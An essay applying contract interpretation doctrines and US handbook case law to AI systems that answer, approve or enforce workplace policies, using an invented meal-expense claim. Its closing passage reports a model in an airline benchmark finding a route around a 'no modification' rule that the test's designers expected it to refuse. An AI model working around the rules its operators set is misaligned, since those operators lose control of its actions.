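# Contract interpretation doctrines as models for AI that reads workplace policies

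## Workplace rules and the AI systems that read them

Contract interpretation is the part of contract law that determines what an agreement's words mean when the parties disagree. Courts and arbitrators have developed several doctrines for this, which can give different answers for the same sentence. These doctrines have a new use because companies now rely on policy-reading AI, meaning language-model systems that answer questions about an organization's written rules, apply them or enforce them. Such a system needs a way to interpret a rule that does not quite fit the case at hand, and whoever configures the system chooses one, knowingly or not.

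### The documents

An employee handbook sets out the general conditions of working at a company, such as hours, leave, travel, conduct and discipline. Internal policies cover single subjects in more detail, such as expenses or data security, and HR and finance staff use them as much as other employees do. Vendor terms are the conditions on which a supplier provides software, equipment or services. A collective agreement is a contract between an employer and a union that governs the terms of work. It usually provides for grievance arbitration, a private procedure in which a neutral arbitrator decides disputes under the agreement.

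Several doctrines depend on who wrote the text. The drafter is the party that wrote the document, and the non-drafting party is the one that accepted it or works under it. An employer drafts its handbook, and a supplier usually drafts vendor terms, so a company that writes the rules for its own staff is usually the non-drafting party when it buys software. Vendor terms are often a standard-form contract, which the supplier offers on fixed terms and the customer can only accept or refuse. A new employee is in much the same position with a handbook, whether or not the handbook is legally binding. Both sides bargain over the wording of a collective agreement, so neither is plainly the drafter.

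### What the systems do

The simplest job is answering staff questions. Microsoft runs an Employee Self-Service Agent for its more than 200,000 employees, covering HR, IT support and campus services. Microsoft's *The case for AI in employee assistance* describes how the company prepared it. Staff first checked the existing policy content for outdated or duplicate pages and assigned expert owners to it. They also wrote rules for which sources the agent should prefer in ambiguous cases and when it should ask a clarifying question. If the agent cannot resolve a request, it passes the employee and the chat history to a person. Microsoft also restricts the agent to vetted sources and fits the answer to the employee's country, so somebody in the United States does not receive the HR policy for India.

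Microsoft planned to close the central email address for HR questions, so most employees would see the agent's reading of a policy first. HR staff rated the accuracy of its answers by hand during development, but the headline figures cover ticket volume and satisfaction. The company aimed to cut monthly HR tickets by 44 percent by mid-2026. When it gave the agent a single document on the return to the office, satisfaction with answers on that topic rose from 85 to 98 percent.

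IBM's figures for AskHR, its internal assistant, have the same limit. The assistant draws on 7,000 policy pages, according to IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI*. In 2024 it handled 11.5 million interactions, and IBM's *Embracing the future of HR by becoming an AI-first enterprise* reports that 94 percent of them ended without a referral to an HR specialist. An employee who gets a wrong answer about leave may believe it, and the interaction will still count among the 94 percent.

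When an AI system approves or refuses requests, its reading of the policy directly affects somebody's money. Ramp, a company that sells expense-management software, built an agent that checks each expense against the customer's written policy. According to Ramp's *How To Build Agents Users Can Trust*, the agent approves expenses that clearly match the policy, rejects those that clearly conflict with it, and sends everything else to a person. Ramp's engineers decided against a numerical confidence score because language models tend to return 70 or 80 percent whatever the case. Instead, the agent links its explanation to the section of the policy it relied on, and customers can add fixed rules, such as dollar limits, that no model may override. In 2025 the agent was fully handling more than 65 percent of approvals at Ramp itself. Ramp's *It's time to rewrite your expense policy for AI* reports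 that the agent handles more than a million expenses a month across its customers, and that three out of four expenses that comply with policy go through without a human seeing them.

A company that uses AI to administer supplier terms is usually working with terms that someone else drafted. Microsoft (2026) describes IntelLicense, a system that combines the company's third-party software contracts with their cost and data on how much employees use each product. The team counted 19 separate systems that held relevant licensing data. Procurement staff now use the combined record in disputes with suppliers who want to charge for overuse, which become disputes about interpretation when the two sides disagree about what counts as a "user". Microsoft also checks suppliers' data submissions against sustainability guidelines that it drafted itself, and it reports that more than half of those checks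 involve no analyst.

OpenAI (2025) involves people more closely in the decision. Its finance team built an agent to help with more than a thousand contracts a month, mostly OpenAI's own enterprise deals. The agent extracts the terms and flags non-standard ones, giving a reason and a reference for each. Finance staff then review the output.

Flagging violations is the job with the most at stake for the individual, but companies publish less about it. The nearest well-documented example concerns the quality of phone calls. Bot Mutiny's *Co-op AI Call Monitoring Scores Probate Staff* (2026) relays an October 8, 2026 Guardian report about Co-op Legal Services, a British provider of wills and probate advice. An OpenAI model there assesses more than 50 aspects of each call between staff and clients and gives managers pass and fail scores, which they use to analyze performance. A whistleblower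 called the system "oppressive and dystopian". *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026) reports that the company rejects that description and maintains that the AI supports decisions but does not make them. A system that flags misconduct would similarly apply a criterion to a record of what somebody did and send the result to a manager.

Workers may not be able to see the criteria an AI system applies to them. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, report on a survey of British call centres in telecoms and finance, where 81.3 percent of respondents face constant voice recording, typically with software that rates the emotional tone of the call. Workers described unexplained drops in their scores and could not see the standards behind them. They felt less negative about the tools where managers could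 correct the AI's mistakes and workers could challenge a score. Both sides need to be able to read a rule to argue about what it means, and these workers cannot read the rules used to score them.

### Why the text does not settle every case

Companies leave a lot out of their rules. Ramp analyzed 10,000 expense policies and found that 66 percent set a daily meal cap, 65 percent set a threshold for receipts, 48 percent set a filing deadline and only 7 percent specified an allowable amount for flights. Companies with vague policies had roughly twice as many expenses flagged for human review. Ramp sells a tool for rewriting policies, and companies with vague policies may also differ from the others in other ways, so the doubling is only a rough guide to the effect of vague wording.

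A rule can be unclear in several ways. Its wording is ambiguous if reasonable readers can give it two or more distinct meanings. For example, if contractors must submit "biweekly" timesheets, the word can mean twice a week or every two weeks. Dictionaries give both senses, so rereading the word won't settle which one is meant.

A vague term is clear in central cases and becomes less certain towards the edges. A ban on "unprofessional conduct" plainly covers screaming at a customer and plainly does not cover yawning in a long meeting, but it is unclear whether it covers a sarcastic reply in the team chat. Expense policies have the same problem with "reasonable" and "appropriate", which Ramp advises its customers to replace with dollar amounts.

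A gap is a case the text does not cover. Suppose a policy requires departing employees to hand in their laptops at the front desk on their last day, and one works from home 900 miles from the nearest office. The wording is clear, but someone still has to decide who pays for the courier and whether the employee is in breach until the laptop arrives.

A policy-reading AI needs different remedies for ambiguity, vagueness and gaps. If the wording is ambiguous, the system can list the few possible meanings before it chooses one or asks. If a term is vague, it has to draw a line that the drafter did not draw. If the policy has a gap, the system has to supply a rule or admit that there is none. Ramp's *Policy Suggestions & the Policy Agent* adds contradictions, such as two pages of the same policy giving different limits, and warns that all of these problems lead to more manual review and inconsistent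 outcomes.

Better drafting removes part of the problem. Among customers who had used Ramp's agent for at least six months, the share of cases the agent could not decide fell by roughly 60 percent between the first month and the sixth, as finance teams tightened their policies in response to its suggestions. Ramp expects that some novel situations and edge cases will always need a person. The employer also decides how to clarify the policy, and its choices may or may not suit employees.

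Lawyers use the term extrinsic evidence for anything outside a document that somebody offers to show what it means, such as emails, earlier drafts or later conduct. Ramp's agent already uses some. In gray areas it considers vendor history, the submitter's patterns and how similar transactions were decided. But when Ramp's engineers assembled cases to test the agent, they found that finance teams often approve expenses that are reasonable but not fully within policy. Treating those approvals as correct could have made the agent too lenient, so a team at Ramp reviewed the test cases and set the right answers itself. The agent can therefore be guided by a pattern of approvals that the engineers would count as mistakes when grading it. There are good reasons not to copy every careless approval, but a company that has waived a limit for years may have changed its rule in practice, and an employee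 who relied on the waiver would be unlikely to see it as a mistake.

### The meal claim

An invented case combines these difficulties. Under its handbook, a company pays for meals "up to $60 per day" on business travel, and claims "must be filed within 30 days". An employee leaves on a trip at 2 p.m. on Monday and returns at 1 p.m. on Tuesday. She spends $55 on meals on Monday and $40 on Tuesday, $95 in all, and files her claim on day 40. For three years the company has paid claims filed as late as day 45. The company also tells new staff, on an onboarding slide, that it covers meals on trips.

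Three payouts are possible on the words of the handbook:

| Reading | Calculation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| "Day" is a calendar day | Monday's $55 and Tuesday's $40 each fall under a separate $60 cap | $95 |
| "Day" is a 24-hour period | The trip lasted 23 hours, so a single $60 cap applies to the whole $95 | $60 |
| The deadline is strict | Day 40 is past day 30, so the claim fails whatever "day" means | $0 |

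The word "day" is ambiguous in the sense just given, and the choice of reading makes a $35 difference. The deadline raises a different problem. Day 40 is clearly past the 30-day limit, but the handbook does not specify what happens to a late claim. The claim might lapse, need a manager's signature, or only prompt a reminder to the employee. A reader could take "must" to settle the question or conclude that the handbook leaves a gap. The three years of late payments and the onboarding slide are extrinsic evidence, and both seem to favor the employee, though the slide mentions neither a cap nor a deadline and may be just a friendly summary.

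These rules are ordinary. The median daily cap in Ramp's sample was $75 and deadlines were usually around 14 days, so the invented company's cap is a little lower than most and its deadline is longer. A manager who misreads "day" affects only the few people whose claims they review, but a policy-reading AI will tend to apply the same reading to every overnight trip in the company, so the $35 adds up.

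### The doctrines

The following sections apply each of the main doctrines to the meal claim. Under the plain meaning rule, readers give words their ordinary meaning where it is clear and exclude extrinsic evidence that would change it. Contextualists consider the surrounding circumstances from the start, because they believe nobody can tell whether words are clear without knowing the setting in which they were used. Contra proferentem, Latin for "against the one who puts it forward", resolves an ambiguity against the drafter. Under the doctrine of reasonable expectations, which comes from insurance law, courts protect what the non-drafting party could reasonably expect from the document, in some versions even when its wording contradicts that expectation.

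The remaining doctrines concern conduct and fairness. Course of dealing is how the same parties behaved under earlier contracts, which a court may use to interpret their present one. Past practice, a doctrine of labor arbitration, allows an arbitrator to treat a workplace's long-accepted way of doing things as binding. Just cause requires an employer to show a fair and sufficient reason for discipline, and the related requirement of fair notice requires that the employee could have known the rule and the likely penalty beforehand. Most of these doctrines developed in disputes over contracts, but a handbook is not always a contract.

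## Whether contract law is the right model

Most employment in the United States is at will, meaning that either side may end it at any time without giving a reason. Hillman (2015), in *Drafting Chapter 2 of the ALI's Employment Law Restatement*, notes that 49 states treat this as the default rule. Courts traditionally held that an employer free to dismiss anyone on any day was also free to ignore its own handbook. Befort (2017), in *Employee Handbooks and Policy Statements*, writes that in the 1980s judges increasingly began to hold employers to what they had published.

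### When a handbook binds the employer

*Toussaint v. Blue Cross* (1980) was an early and influential Michigan case. When Blue Cross hired Charles Toussaint, it told him he would keep his job as long as he was "doing his job", and gave him a manual under which it could dismiss employees only for cause. The court reasoned that an employer gets an "orderly, cooperative and loyal work force" in return for publishing its policies, so employees could hold it to those policies even if they knew none of the details and even though the employer could change them.

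Pine River State Bank in Minnesota hired Richard Mettille as a loan officer on an oral agreement and some months later gave its staff a printed handbook. Its "Job Security" section described banking as a stable line of work. Its "Disciplinary Policy" section set out reprimands and possible suspension, with discharge only for an employee whose conduct did not improve. After a review found serious errors in 57 of Mettille's loan files, the bank's president fired him on his return from sick leave without following these steps. In *Pine River State Bank v. Mettille* (1983), the Supreme Court of Minnesota held that the job security section was a general statement of policy, not an offer, but that the disciplinary section was definite enough to be one. Mettille had accepted that offer by staying when he was free to leave. Lawyers call this a unilateral contract, because one side promises and the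 other accepts by acting. The court upheld the jury's finding that he had lost $27,675.

The president wrote the handbook himself and testified that he never intended it to become part of anyone's contract. Under the court's test, an offer depends on the parties' "outward manifestations", not their private intentions.

Hoffmann-La Roche made a similar argument after it dismissed an engineer, Richard Woolley, without following the procedures in its personnel manual. It said the manual only expressed its "philosophy". The Supreme Court of New Jersey, in *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche, Inc.* (1985), replied that courts should read such manuals according to employees' reasonable expectations. It added that when superiors call something company policy, "they mean business". Hardly anyone at the company had an individual contract, so the manual was the most reliable statement of employees' terms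 of employment.

The Illinois Supreme Court stayed closer to ordinary contract law in *Duldulao v. Saint Mary of Nazareth* (1987) and restated that case's test in *Doyle v. Holy Cross Hospital* (1999). The text must contain a promise clear enough that an employee would reasonably take it as an offer. The employer must distribute it in a way that makes the employee aware of its contents and reasonably believe it to be an offer, and the employee must then start or continue work. An employee who never opened the handbook could therefore win in Michigan and lose in Illinois. According to Befort, most states that enforce handbooks use the contract theory, and only a few use estoppel, which protects people who reasonably relied on a promise whether or not they bargained for it. Courts in Georgia, Florida and Missouri still treat handbooks as mere statements of policy.

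These cases concern dismissal, but the Supreme Court of Minnesota pointed out that courts already enforced handbook terms on bonuses and severance pay. In the meal claim, "up to $60 per day" is a very definite promise. The onboarding slide looks more like the bank's remarks on job security.

### Disclaimers and later changes

Employers can usually prevent this with a disclaimer stating that the handbook creates no contract and that employment remains at will. The Supreme Court of New Jersey said it would accept a statement that the employer promises nothing, may change pay and conditions without anyone's agreement, and may fire anybody with or without cause. Under the New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions, the disclaimer must also be conspicuous. Befort reports that a substantial majority of American courts let a clear disclaimer defeat the employee's claim, and that employers almost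 universally include one. In practice, many handbooks are therefore no more binding than they were before 1980.

A disclaimer can still fail if it is hard to find, badly worded or at odds with a specific promise elsewhere in the handbook. *Hall v. City of Plainview* (2021) was a dispute over roughly 45 weeks of unused leave. The handbook had a detailed one-page policy on paid time off and a general disclaimer in its introduction. By five votes to two, the Minnesota Supreme Court found the disclaimer too ambiguous to prevent a contract, according to Taft's *When is Your Employee Handbook a Contract?* The majority called its decision "fact specific". Even so, a meal allowance is more like paid time off than a promise of job security, so an AI should not assume that a general disclaimer at the front of a handbook makes every benefit described later non-binding.

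Employers also rewrite their handbooks. Four Chicago nurses, hired between 1960 and 1972, worked under a 1971 handbook that set the order in which the hospital would lay off staff. In 1983 the hospital added a disclaimer, and in 1991 it discharged all four. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the disclaimer did not bind them, because the hospital had given them nothing in return for the rights it took away. The hospital argued that the nurses had accepted the change by continuing to work. The court observed that, on that view, the nurses could have kept their rights only by quitting. California is more permissive and lets an employer end such a policy after a reasonable time, if it gives reasonable notice and leaves vested benefits intact. In *Modifying At-Will Employment Contracts*, Arnow-Richman proposes requiring reasonable notice for every harmful change that an employer imposes on existing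 staff.

The hospital also objected that colleagues would have different terms depending on when they were hired, and the court accepted that consequence. A policy-reading AI in Illinois may therefore need the employee's hire date and that year's handbook. Checking for outdated pages, as Microsoft did, makes sense for most questions, but a company that deletes its old pages could lose the only version a long-serving employee can enforce.

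### Contracts, internal guides and something like a statute

These doubts don't apply to vendor terms. The customer signs or clicks to accept them, both sides take on obligations, and a court will apply the doctrines of contract interpretation directly. A collective agreement is also a contract, and the employer cannot rewrite it alone. The Supreme Court of New Jersey also contrasted collective agreements with policy manuals in this way, adding that the manuals are often less comprehensive and less definite.

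Many internal policies are not contracts. In an earlier Minnesota case, an employer's "control copy" of its personnel policies contained a rule against dismissal without good cause, but the manuals it gave to employees did not. The court treated the rule as a guide for supervisors. An AI that searches all of a company's documents may present guidance for supervisors in the same way as policies addressed to employees.

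A handbook has features of both a contract and a statute. As in a contract, the employer offers benefits in return for work, and it matters what employees reasonably understood the terms to mean. But the employer also acts like a legislature. It sets general rules for everyone, including people who have never read them, and can usually amend them without asking. Managers are supposed to apply the rules evenly. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes summaries of the law, emphasized these statute-like features in its *Restatement of Employment Law* (2015). It compared the employer to a government agency, which has to follow its own rules until it properly changes them.

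The comparison has a weak basis as a summary of existing law. *A Consumer Warning For The Restatement Of Employment Law* reports Befort's objection that no jurisdiction had adopted it as the reason for enforcing handbooks. It is more useful for someone configuring an AI. It suggests treating like cases alike and applying the policy version in force at the time. It also discourages asking what "the parties" jointly intended by "day", since the employees had no part in choosing the word.

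### The case for borrowing the doctrines

A company can use contract doctrines to interpret a text that binds nobody, because it only needs the method. Researchers have begun to study this kind of borrowing under the name legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) surveys the field and divides it into three pathways. The first uses the content of the law as a standard for what an AI may do. The second adapts methods of legal interpretation to how an AI reasons about unclear rules. The third uses legal relationships, such as that between an agent and the person who instructs the agent, as a design for AI systems.

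The second pathway comes closest to workplace policies. It includes the example of an AI that has standing instructions to "respect privacy" and a user who asks it to identify the owners of anonymous social media accounts. Kolt and colleagues propose that the system compare similar past cases and consider the instruction's purpose, as a judge might. They also cite experiments with canons, the rules of thumb that judges use to read statutes. The survey offers little on contract doctrines or employers' policies, and part of its argument does not apply to such policies. Kolt and colleagues value law largely because it comes from public and accountable institutions. Reading an employer's handbook the same way gives its rules none of that legitimacy, because the handbook does not come from such an institution.

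Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares judges and AI models in more detail. A judge looks for patterns in precedent, and a model produces answers from patterns in its training data. In both cases, several answers may fit the patterns equally well, and something else then has to guide the choice. For judges, Caputo lists considerations such as justice, equity, policy and principle. The comparison is weaker in a workplace because precedents come from the same legal system as the new case and bind the judge, whereas a model's training data may include many other companies' handbooks, none of which binds this employer. But the meal claim does raise the problem of several equally good answers, since $95 and $60 both fit the policy's words.

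The argument for using contract doctrines to interpret workplace policies has four premises. First, employer and employee have partly opposed interests in what a policy means. Second, the wording leaves some cases open. Third, contract law offers tested methods for such cases, and people know whom each method tends to favor. Fourth, most employees never appeal, so the AI's reading is final in practice. If all four hold, a company should choose its method deliberately and be able to say whom it favors.

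The interests of employer and employee clearly conflict when $35 depends on the meaning of the word "day". Hillman adds that non-union employees often lack the bargaining power, information and resources to resist an employer's inducements. But their interests also overlap. Hoffmann-La Roche almost always honored its manual even though it believed it had no duty to, and most of its amendments favored employees. Some rules also put two employees on opposite sides. If an AI reads an unclear harassment policy against the employer that drafted it, the accused may benefit at the expense of the complainant, who did not write the policy either. The premise of opposed interests between employer and employee therefore holds best for pay, leave and expenses.

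Ramp's figures on expense policies support the premise that policies leave some cases open, but they also show that companies can reduce the number of these cases by tightening their wording. The doctrines matter for the cases that remain, and for companies that never rewrite their policies.

Courts have used contract interpretation methods publicly for a long time, so it is fairly well known which side each one tends to favor. But nobody has tested them in the same way on thousands of small claims decided by software, with no lawyers involved. Drafters also respond to doctrines that go against them. After the handbook cases, employers added disclaimers and largely recovered what they had lost. An employer whose AI kept reading "day" in the employee's favor could quickly amend the handbook. Employees would then at least know what they were entitled to, but the new text might be worse for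 them.

The premise is plausible for small sums but doubtful for serious discipline, and the evidence on appeals is indirect. The figures from IBM and Ramp show that most HR queries and compliant expenses never reach a human, but they do not include appeals. Somebody might understandably give up $35 rather than spend an hour writing to the finance department. People have more reason to contest a dismissal, though Mettille raised his claim only after the bank sued him over two unpaid loans, more than a year after firing him.

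### Agent or judge

Even if the premises hold, they assume that the AI is a third party between employer and employee. The employer chooses, configures and pays for the system, much as it hires a payroll clerk, and nobody expects a payroll clerk to resolve doubts against the company. Agency law governs people who act for someone else, the principal. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an agent has authority to act on a reasonable understanding of the principal's instructions and objectives. If the agent knows what the principal meant by a word, that meaning controls. If the finance director has told the AI that "day" means a 24-hour period, a loyal agent would therefore pay $60. On this view, contract doctrines are for judges and arbitrators, who act for neither side.

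The objection has support within the field of legal alignment. In The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Alignment*, the legal scholar Jack Boeglin argues that law is useful for AI because it has long dealt with what goes wrong when people carry out someone else's instructions. Those problems are closer to the ones an agent faces than to the ones a judge faces.

One reply is that, in the handbook cases, courts hold an employer to what its staff could reasonably understand a published rule to mean, if the rule is binding. An agent that applied the finance director's private definition might therefore put the employer, its own principal, in breach. Agency law's doctrine of apparent authority similarly holds a principal to what outsiders reasonably believe about an agent's powers because of the principal's own words or conduct. Neither point helps an employee whose handbook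 contains an effective disclaimer.

The AI may also be unable to find out what the principal meant. The president of Pine River State Bank based his handbook heavily on a model he had picked up at a bankers' seminar. An employer that copies a meal policy in the same way may never have thought about overnight trips, in which case it had no intention about them for the AI to be loyal to. Kolt and colleagues note that agents must sometimes ask the principal for clarification, which is good advice here. But an employer that settles the meaning only after a claim has come in knows what each answer will cost.

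Finally, the employer can instruct its agent to be even-handed, and it has reason to. Befort lists better morale, easier administration and the avoidance of unions among the benefits employers seek from handbooks, and employers are unlikely to get these benefits if staff think the rules are rigged. An AI that reads doubtful terms in the employee's favor on the employer's instructions is still loyal to the employer. The weakness of this approach is that the employer can withdraw the instruction at any time.

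The objection is right about some of the work. When a company's AI reads a supplier's terms in a fee dispute, it acts for the company and needs the contract doctrines mainly to predict what a court would decide. The objection also holds for internal guides that employees never see, where the author's meaning should normally prevail. It is much less convincing when the AI applies a published handbook to an employee's claim, because the company has then asked the AI to decide between the company and the employee. That decision is like a judge's, even if the AI is called an agent.

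### Reading without a hearing

Judges also apply these doctrines within a procedure in which both sides present evidence and argue for a reading, and the loser can usually appeal. In Woolley's case, the New Jersey judges sent the dispute back for trial and left the meaning of the job security terms to a jury if reasonable people could differ about it. Garrison (2016) notes that even whether a policy statement is binding is often a question of fact. A policy-reading AI typically sees only the documents and records that the employer has connected to it. In the meal claim, the employee may not know that the company has paid other late claims. She could demand records of those payments in a lawsuit, but she has no such right when she asks the AI.

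Doctrines that depend on conduct are weakened most by the lack of a hearing. Reading an ambiguity against the drafter is affected less, because it requires little more than the text and the knowledge of who wrote it. But without an appeal to correct a bad reading, the initial choice of method matters more.

Companies can supply some of the missing procedure. Kolt and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to justify high-stakes decisions, and Ramp's agent links its explanations to the policy section it relied on. In the meal claim, a fuller notice would list the two possible meanings of "day", which one the system used, what the other would have paid, and who can review the decision. Review by someone who works for the company that wrote the policy still falls short of a hearing, and some scholars doubt that a model's reading can be legitimate under any procedure. An employee under a collective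 agreement can usually turn to grievance arbitration, but a non-union employee whose handbook carries a valid disclaimer may have nobody outside the company to ask.

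## The plain meaning rule

Under the plain meaning rule, if the text of a contract is unambiguous on its face, a court applies it as written and excludes extrinsic evidence of what the parties meant. Lawyers also call this the four-corners rule because the judge looks only within the four corners of the document. For example, if an employee files a meal claim ten days late and points out that the company has paid late claims before, a court that follows the rule may refuse to consider those payments.

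Silverstein (2019), in *Contract Interpretation Enforcement Costs*, divides contract interpretation into two stages. The judge first decides, using only the contract, whether the disputed words are "reasonably susceptible" to more than one meaning. If they have only one reasonable meaning, the judge applies it to the facts and the inquiry ends. Otherwise, the parties can introduce emails, negotiations and other extrinsic evidence in the second stage. A jury then decides the meaning if the evidence could reasonably support either side.

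Even courts that apply the rule strictly make an exception when clear words turn out to fit two things. In the classic English case, the parties contracted for cotton arriving on the ship "Peerless", but there were two ships of that name. A handbook that tells staff to send claims to "the finance manager" has the same problem if the company employs two.

### A land sale in New York

Kaye (1990) applied the rule for New York's highest court in *W.W.W. Associates, Inc. v. Giancontieri*. In October 1986 a developer agreed to buy two acres in Suffolk County for $750,000 to build housing for senior citizens. The sellers faced a lawsuit over the land, so the parties added a paragraph 31 to their printed form. If the lawsuit delayed the closing and had not ended by June 1, 1987, "either party" could cancel and the buyer would get its deposit back. In May the lawsuit was still pending, but the buyer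 said it was ready to close anyway and sued to compel the sale. The sellers canceled on June 2.

The buyer argued that the parties had added paragraph 31 only to protect the buyer, which feared that the lawsuit would stop it from getting a construction loan. In New York a party can waive a condition that exists solely for its own benefit, so if the buyer was right, the sellers could not use the paragraph to get out of the sale. The buyer's vice-president gave this account under oath, and the sellers did not dispute it. The intermediate appeal court accepted it and ordered the sale.

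The highest court unanimously reversed that decision. Kaye started with the text, which gave the right to cancel to "either party." Neighboring paragraphs gave other cancellation rights to the buyer alone, including one within ten days of signing, so the parties knew how to write a one-sided right. Under the contract, the sellers were also lending the buyer two thirds of the price, so they might want to cancel and sell to somebody else for cash if the lawsuit dragged on. Kaye found no ambiguity and held that the buyer could not use outside evidence to create one, so the case never reached the second stage.

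Excluding the buyer's account decided the outcome. Kaye accepted that the account, which was undisputed, would have defeated the sellers' motion if it had been material. The court may therefore have enforced a different bargain from the one the parties thought they were making in 1986.

### Literalism and the parol evidence rule

Courts that follow the plain meaning rule read the whole document, as Kaye did, while a literal reader takes each phrase on its own and gives it the broadest meaning its words allow. In *Hudson-Port Ewen Associates, L.P. v. Kuo* (1991), the same court held that if the rest of the contract clears up an ambiguous clause, courts have no reason to consider outside evidence.

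A Pittsburgh school policy defined a weapon as any of several listed items, including knives, firearms and explosives, or any other "tool, instrument or implement capable of inflicting serious bodily injury". A sharpened pencil can inflict such an injury, so a literal reader would call it a weapon. Martínez (2025) recounts in *Traditional and Computational Canons* how a Pennsylvania court instead read the general words in light of the listed items and held that a pencil was not a weapon. An AI that retrieves only one paragraph of a handbook cannot do this, because it needs the surrounding sections to judge whether a meaning is plain.

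People also confuse the plain meaning rule with the parol evidence rule, which stops a party from using outside evidence to add to or contradict a complete written agreement. The plain meaning rule concerns what the written words mean. The two rules overlap so much that the New York State Bar Association's *What Is the Parol Evidence Rule?* defines the parol evidence rule partly in terms of clear and unambiguous contracts.

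Graffeo (2013) applied both the plain meaning rule and the parol evidence rule in *Schron v Troutman Sanders LLP*. An investor held an option to buy nearly all of a nursing-home company for $100 million, in return for certain promises and "other good and valuable consideration". The company argued that this phrase referred to a separate $100 million loan, which it said it had never received. Graffeo held that the stock phrase was not ambiguous, which is a question of plain meaning. She also held that reading the loan into the option would add an obligation the parties had not written down, which is what the parol evidence rule guards against. The contract had a merger clause, which stated that the document contained the whole agreement.

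In the meal claim, the employee might offer the onboarding slide as evidence of what "day" means, and the plain meaning rule would determine whether the slide could be considered. If she offered it as a separate promise to pay for all meals without a cap, the parol evidence rule would apply instead. That rule is a poor fit for most handbooks, since a company that also publishes separate policies, slides and help pages is unlikely to have put its whole agreement into one document.

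### Predictability and cost

Kaye supported the rule because outside evidence lets in false claims and perjury, witnesses die or forget, and juries may misjudge what they hear. Workplaces have similar problems. The people who wrote a policy leave the company, and pressure on this quarter's budget may distort a manager's memory of what the policy was for.

The rule also protects people who have only the text. A new employee can read the handbook before booking a trip, but she cannot search the finance team's emails. If the AI's answer depends on those emails, she has no way to predict it.

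Supporters of the rule, often called textualists, also argue that it saves money. They expect parties to draft more carefully when courts look only at the document, and judges to dismiss weak claims before the parties spend heavily on evidence. Some opponents think the rule costs more, because parties write longer contracts with more terms that can conflict. Silverstein tested both predictions in states whose courts had moved away from the rule, using twelve measures of the amount of litigation over interpretation before and after the change. None showed a statistically significant difference. In an earlier comparison between states, thirteen of fourteen measures showed no significant difference, and the other showed more litigation where courts followed the rule.

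These studies counted lawsuits and how far they went but did not measure their cost, and Silverstein acknowledges other limits in the method. Even so, they leave the cost argument with little support. That argument is even weaker for an AI that reads policies, because it can search three years of expense records in seconds, although someone may need to check what the records show. The predictability argument is stronger, because an employee benefits from knowing what the company will pay even if she would never sue over a dinner expense.

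### Do readers agree on what is plain?

The rule only works if judges can recognize plain text, and critics doubt that they can. Silverstein quotes the commentator Peter Linzer, who calls appeal courts' reviews of these decisions "often arbitrary and extremely subjective". In 1950 the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued that nearly every canon a judge might cite has an opposite that would justify the opposite result, so on this view judges choose the result first and then call the text plain.

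Martínez tested this in a preregistered experiment, fixing the main analyses in advance. The experiment drew on 180 real disputes in which a judge claimed to follow the plain meaning of a text and preferred one interpretive tool to a rival. Each participant read short versions of eight disputes and answered a yes-or-no question about each. One question was whether a law against letting any "horse, mule, cattle, hog, sheep, or goat" run loose on enclosed land covered a turkey.

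| Result | 4,533 non-lawyers | 2,373 lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share choosing the majority reading | 74.7% | 77.3% |
| Disputes in which at least two thirds agreed | 127 of 180 | 132 of 180 |
| Disputes in which the court chose the majority reading | 139 of 180 | 143 of 180 |
| Average confidence in one's own reading | 86.5% | 89.4% |

The results count against the harshest critics. Readers did not split close to evenly, as they would have if language were as open as Llewellyn suggested. Judges matched the majority of readers in about four cases out of five, which they would not have done if they used canons only to justify their preferences.

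It is much less clear that the texts were plain. With two possible answers, the majority is always at least 50 percent, so an average of 75 percent is only halfway between an even split and unanimity. In 53 of the disputes, fewer than two thirds of the non-lawyers agreed on a reading that a judge had treated as plain meaning. When a quarter of attentive readers take a sentence the other way, it seems fair to call it reasonably susceptible to two meanings. A judge applying that test might have admitted outside evidence in many of these cases.

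Participants were also far more confident than their level of agreement justified, so a reader's certainty is poor evidence that a text's meaning is plain. The experiment could not show whether the majority reading was the one the drafters intended, or whether emails and past conduct would have changed anyone's mind. All the disputes had also reached a court, and most questions about a handbook are probably easier to answer than those.

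When a clear majority of non-lawyers favored one reading, lawyers predicted it correctly only 56 percent of the time, compared with about 67 percent for other non-lawyers. The two groups' majorities differed in 34 of the 180 disputes. Courts that enforce handbooks generally ask what an employee would reasonably have understood. A company that wants to know whether a sentence is plain would therefore do better to show it to a dozen employees than to ask its legal department.

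### The deadline and the day

The deadline in the meal claim looks plain, since day 40 is not "within 30 days". A court applying the rule would not read "30 days" as "45 days", even after three years of late payments. Labor arbitrators sometimes let a long practice override clear text, but under a different doctrine.

But the handbook doesn't specify what happens to a late claim, so a court would look elsewhere in the document for an answer. If the section on training costs included a warning that the company "will not pay" late requests, and the section on meals did not, the employee could argue, much as Kaye reasoned in the land case, that the drafter knew how to write a forfeiture and did not write one for meals. Without such a clue, a strict reader would probably pay nothing, since a deadline seems to have little meaning if missing it has no consequence. A more cautious reader would treat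 the consequence as a gap in the handbook.

"Day" is a better candidate for the second stage, because a calendar day and a 24-hour period are both ordinary meanings. The handbook's 30-day deadline presumably counts calendar days, and a reader might expect "day" to mean the same thing in both places, which would give the employee $95. This supports the calendar-day reading but doesn't settle it, because people use the word both ways. If the ambiguity remains, the company's records become relevant, since they may show how it has treated other overnight trips.

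An AI following the rule would therefore have to use the payment records to learn how the company counts a day, but ignore them as evidence that it accepts late claims. Judges are used to setting evidence aside in this way, but jurors may find it hard, and so may a language model that receives the handbook and the payment records in one prompt. A safer design would first give the model only the handbook and ask whether the disputed words have more than one reasonable meaning, then retrieve the records only if they do. Ramp's expense agent does something similar when it considers past decisions in gray areas.

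### The airline upgrade

The same issues arise with an airline's policy in *$\tau^2$-Bench* (2025), a well-known AI test. A model acts as a customer service agent and must follow written rules when dealing with simulated customers. One rule is that "basic economy flights cannot be modified", and another is that "all reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights". Customers pay the difference if the new cabin costs more and get a refund if it costs less.

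Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, published in November 2025, describes a test in which a distressed customer with a basic economy ticket needed to travel two days later. The model worked out that the rules allowed it to upgrade the customer to economy and then change the flights, since economy tickets could be changed. It noted that this would cost more but called it "a legitimate path within the policy". The test's designers had expected a refusal, so the answer was scored as a failure.

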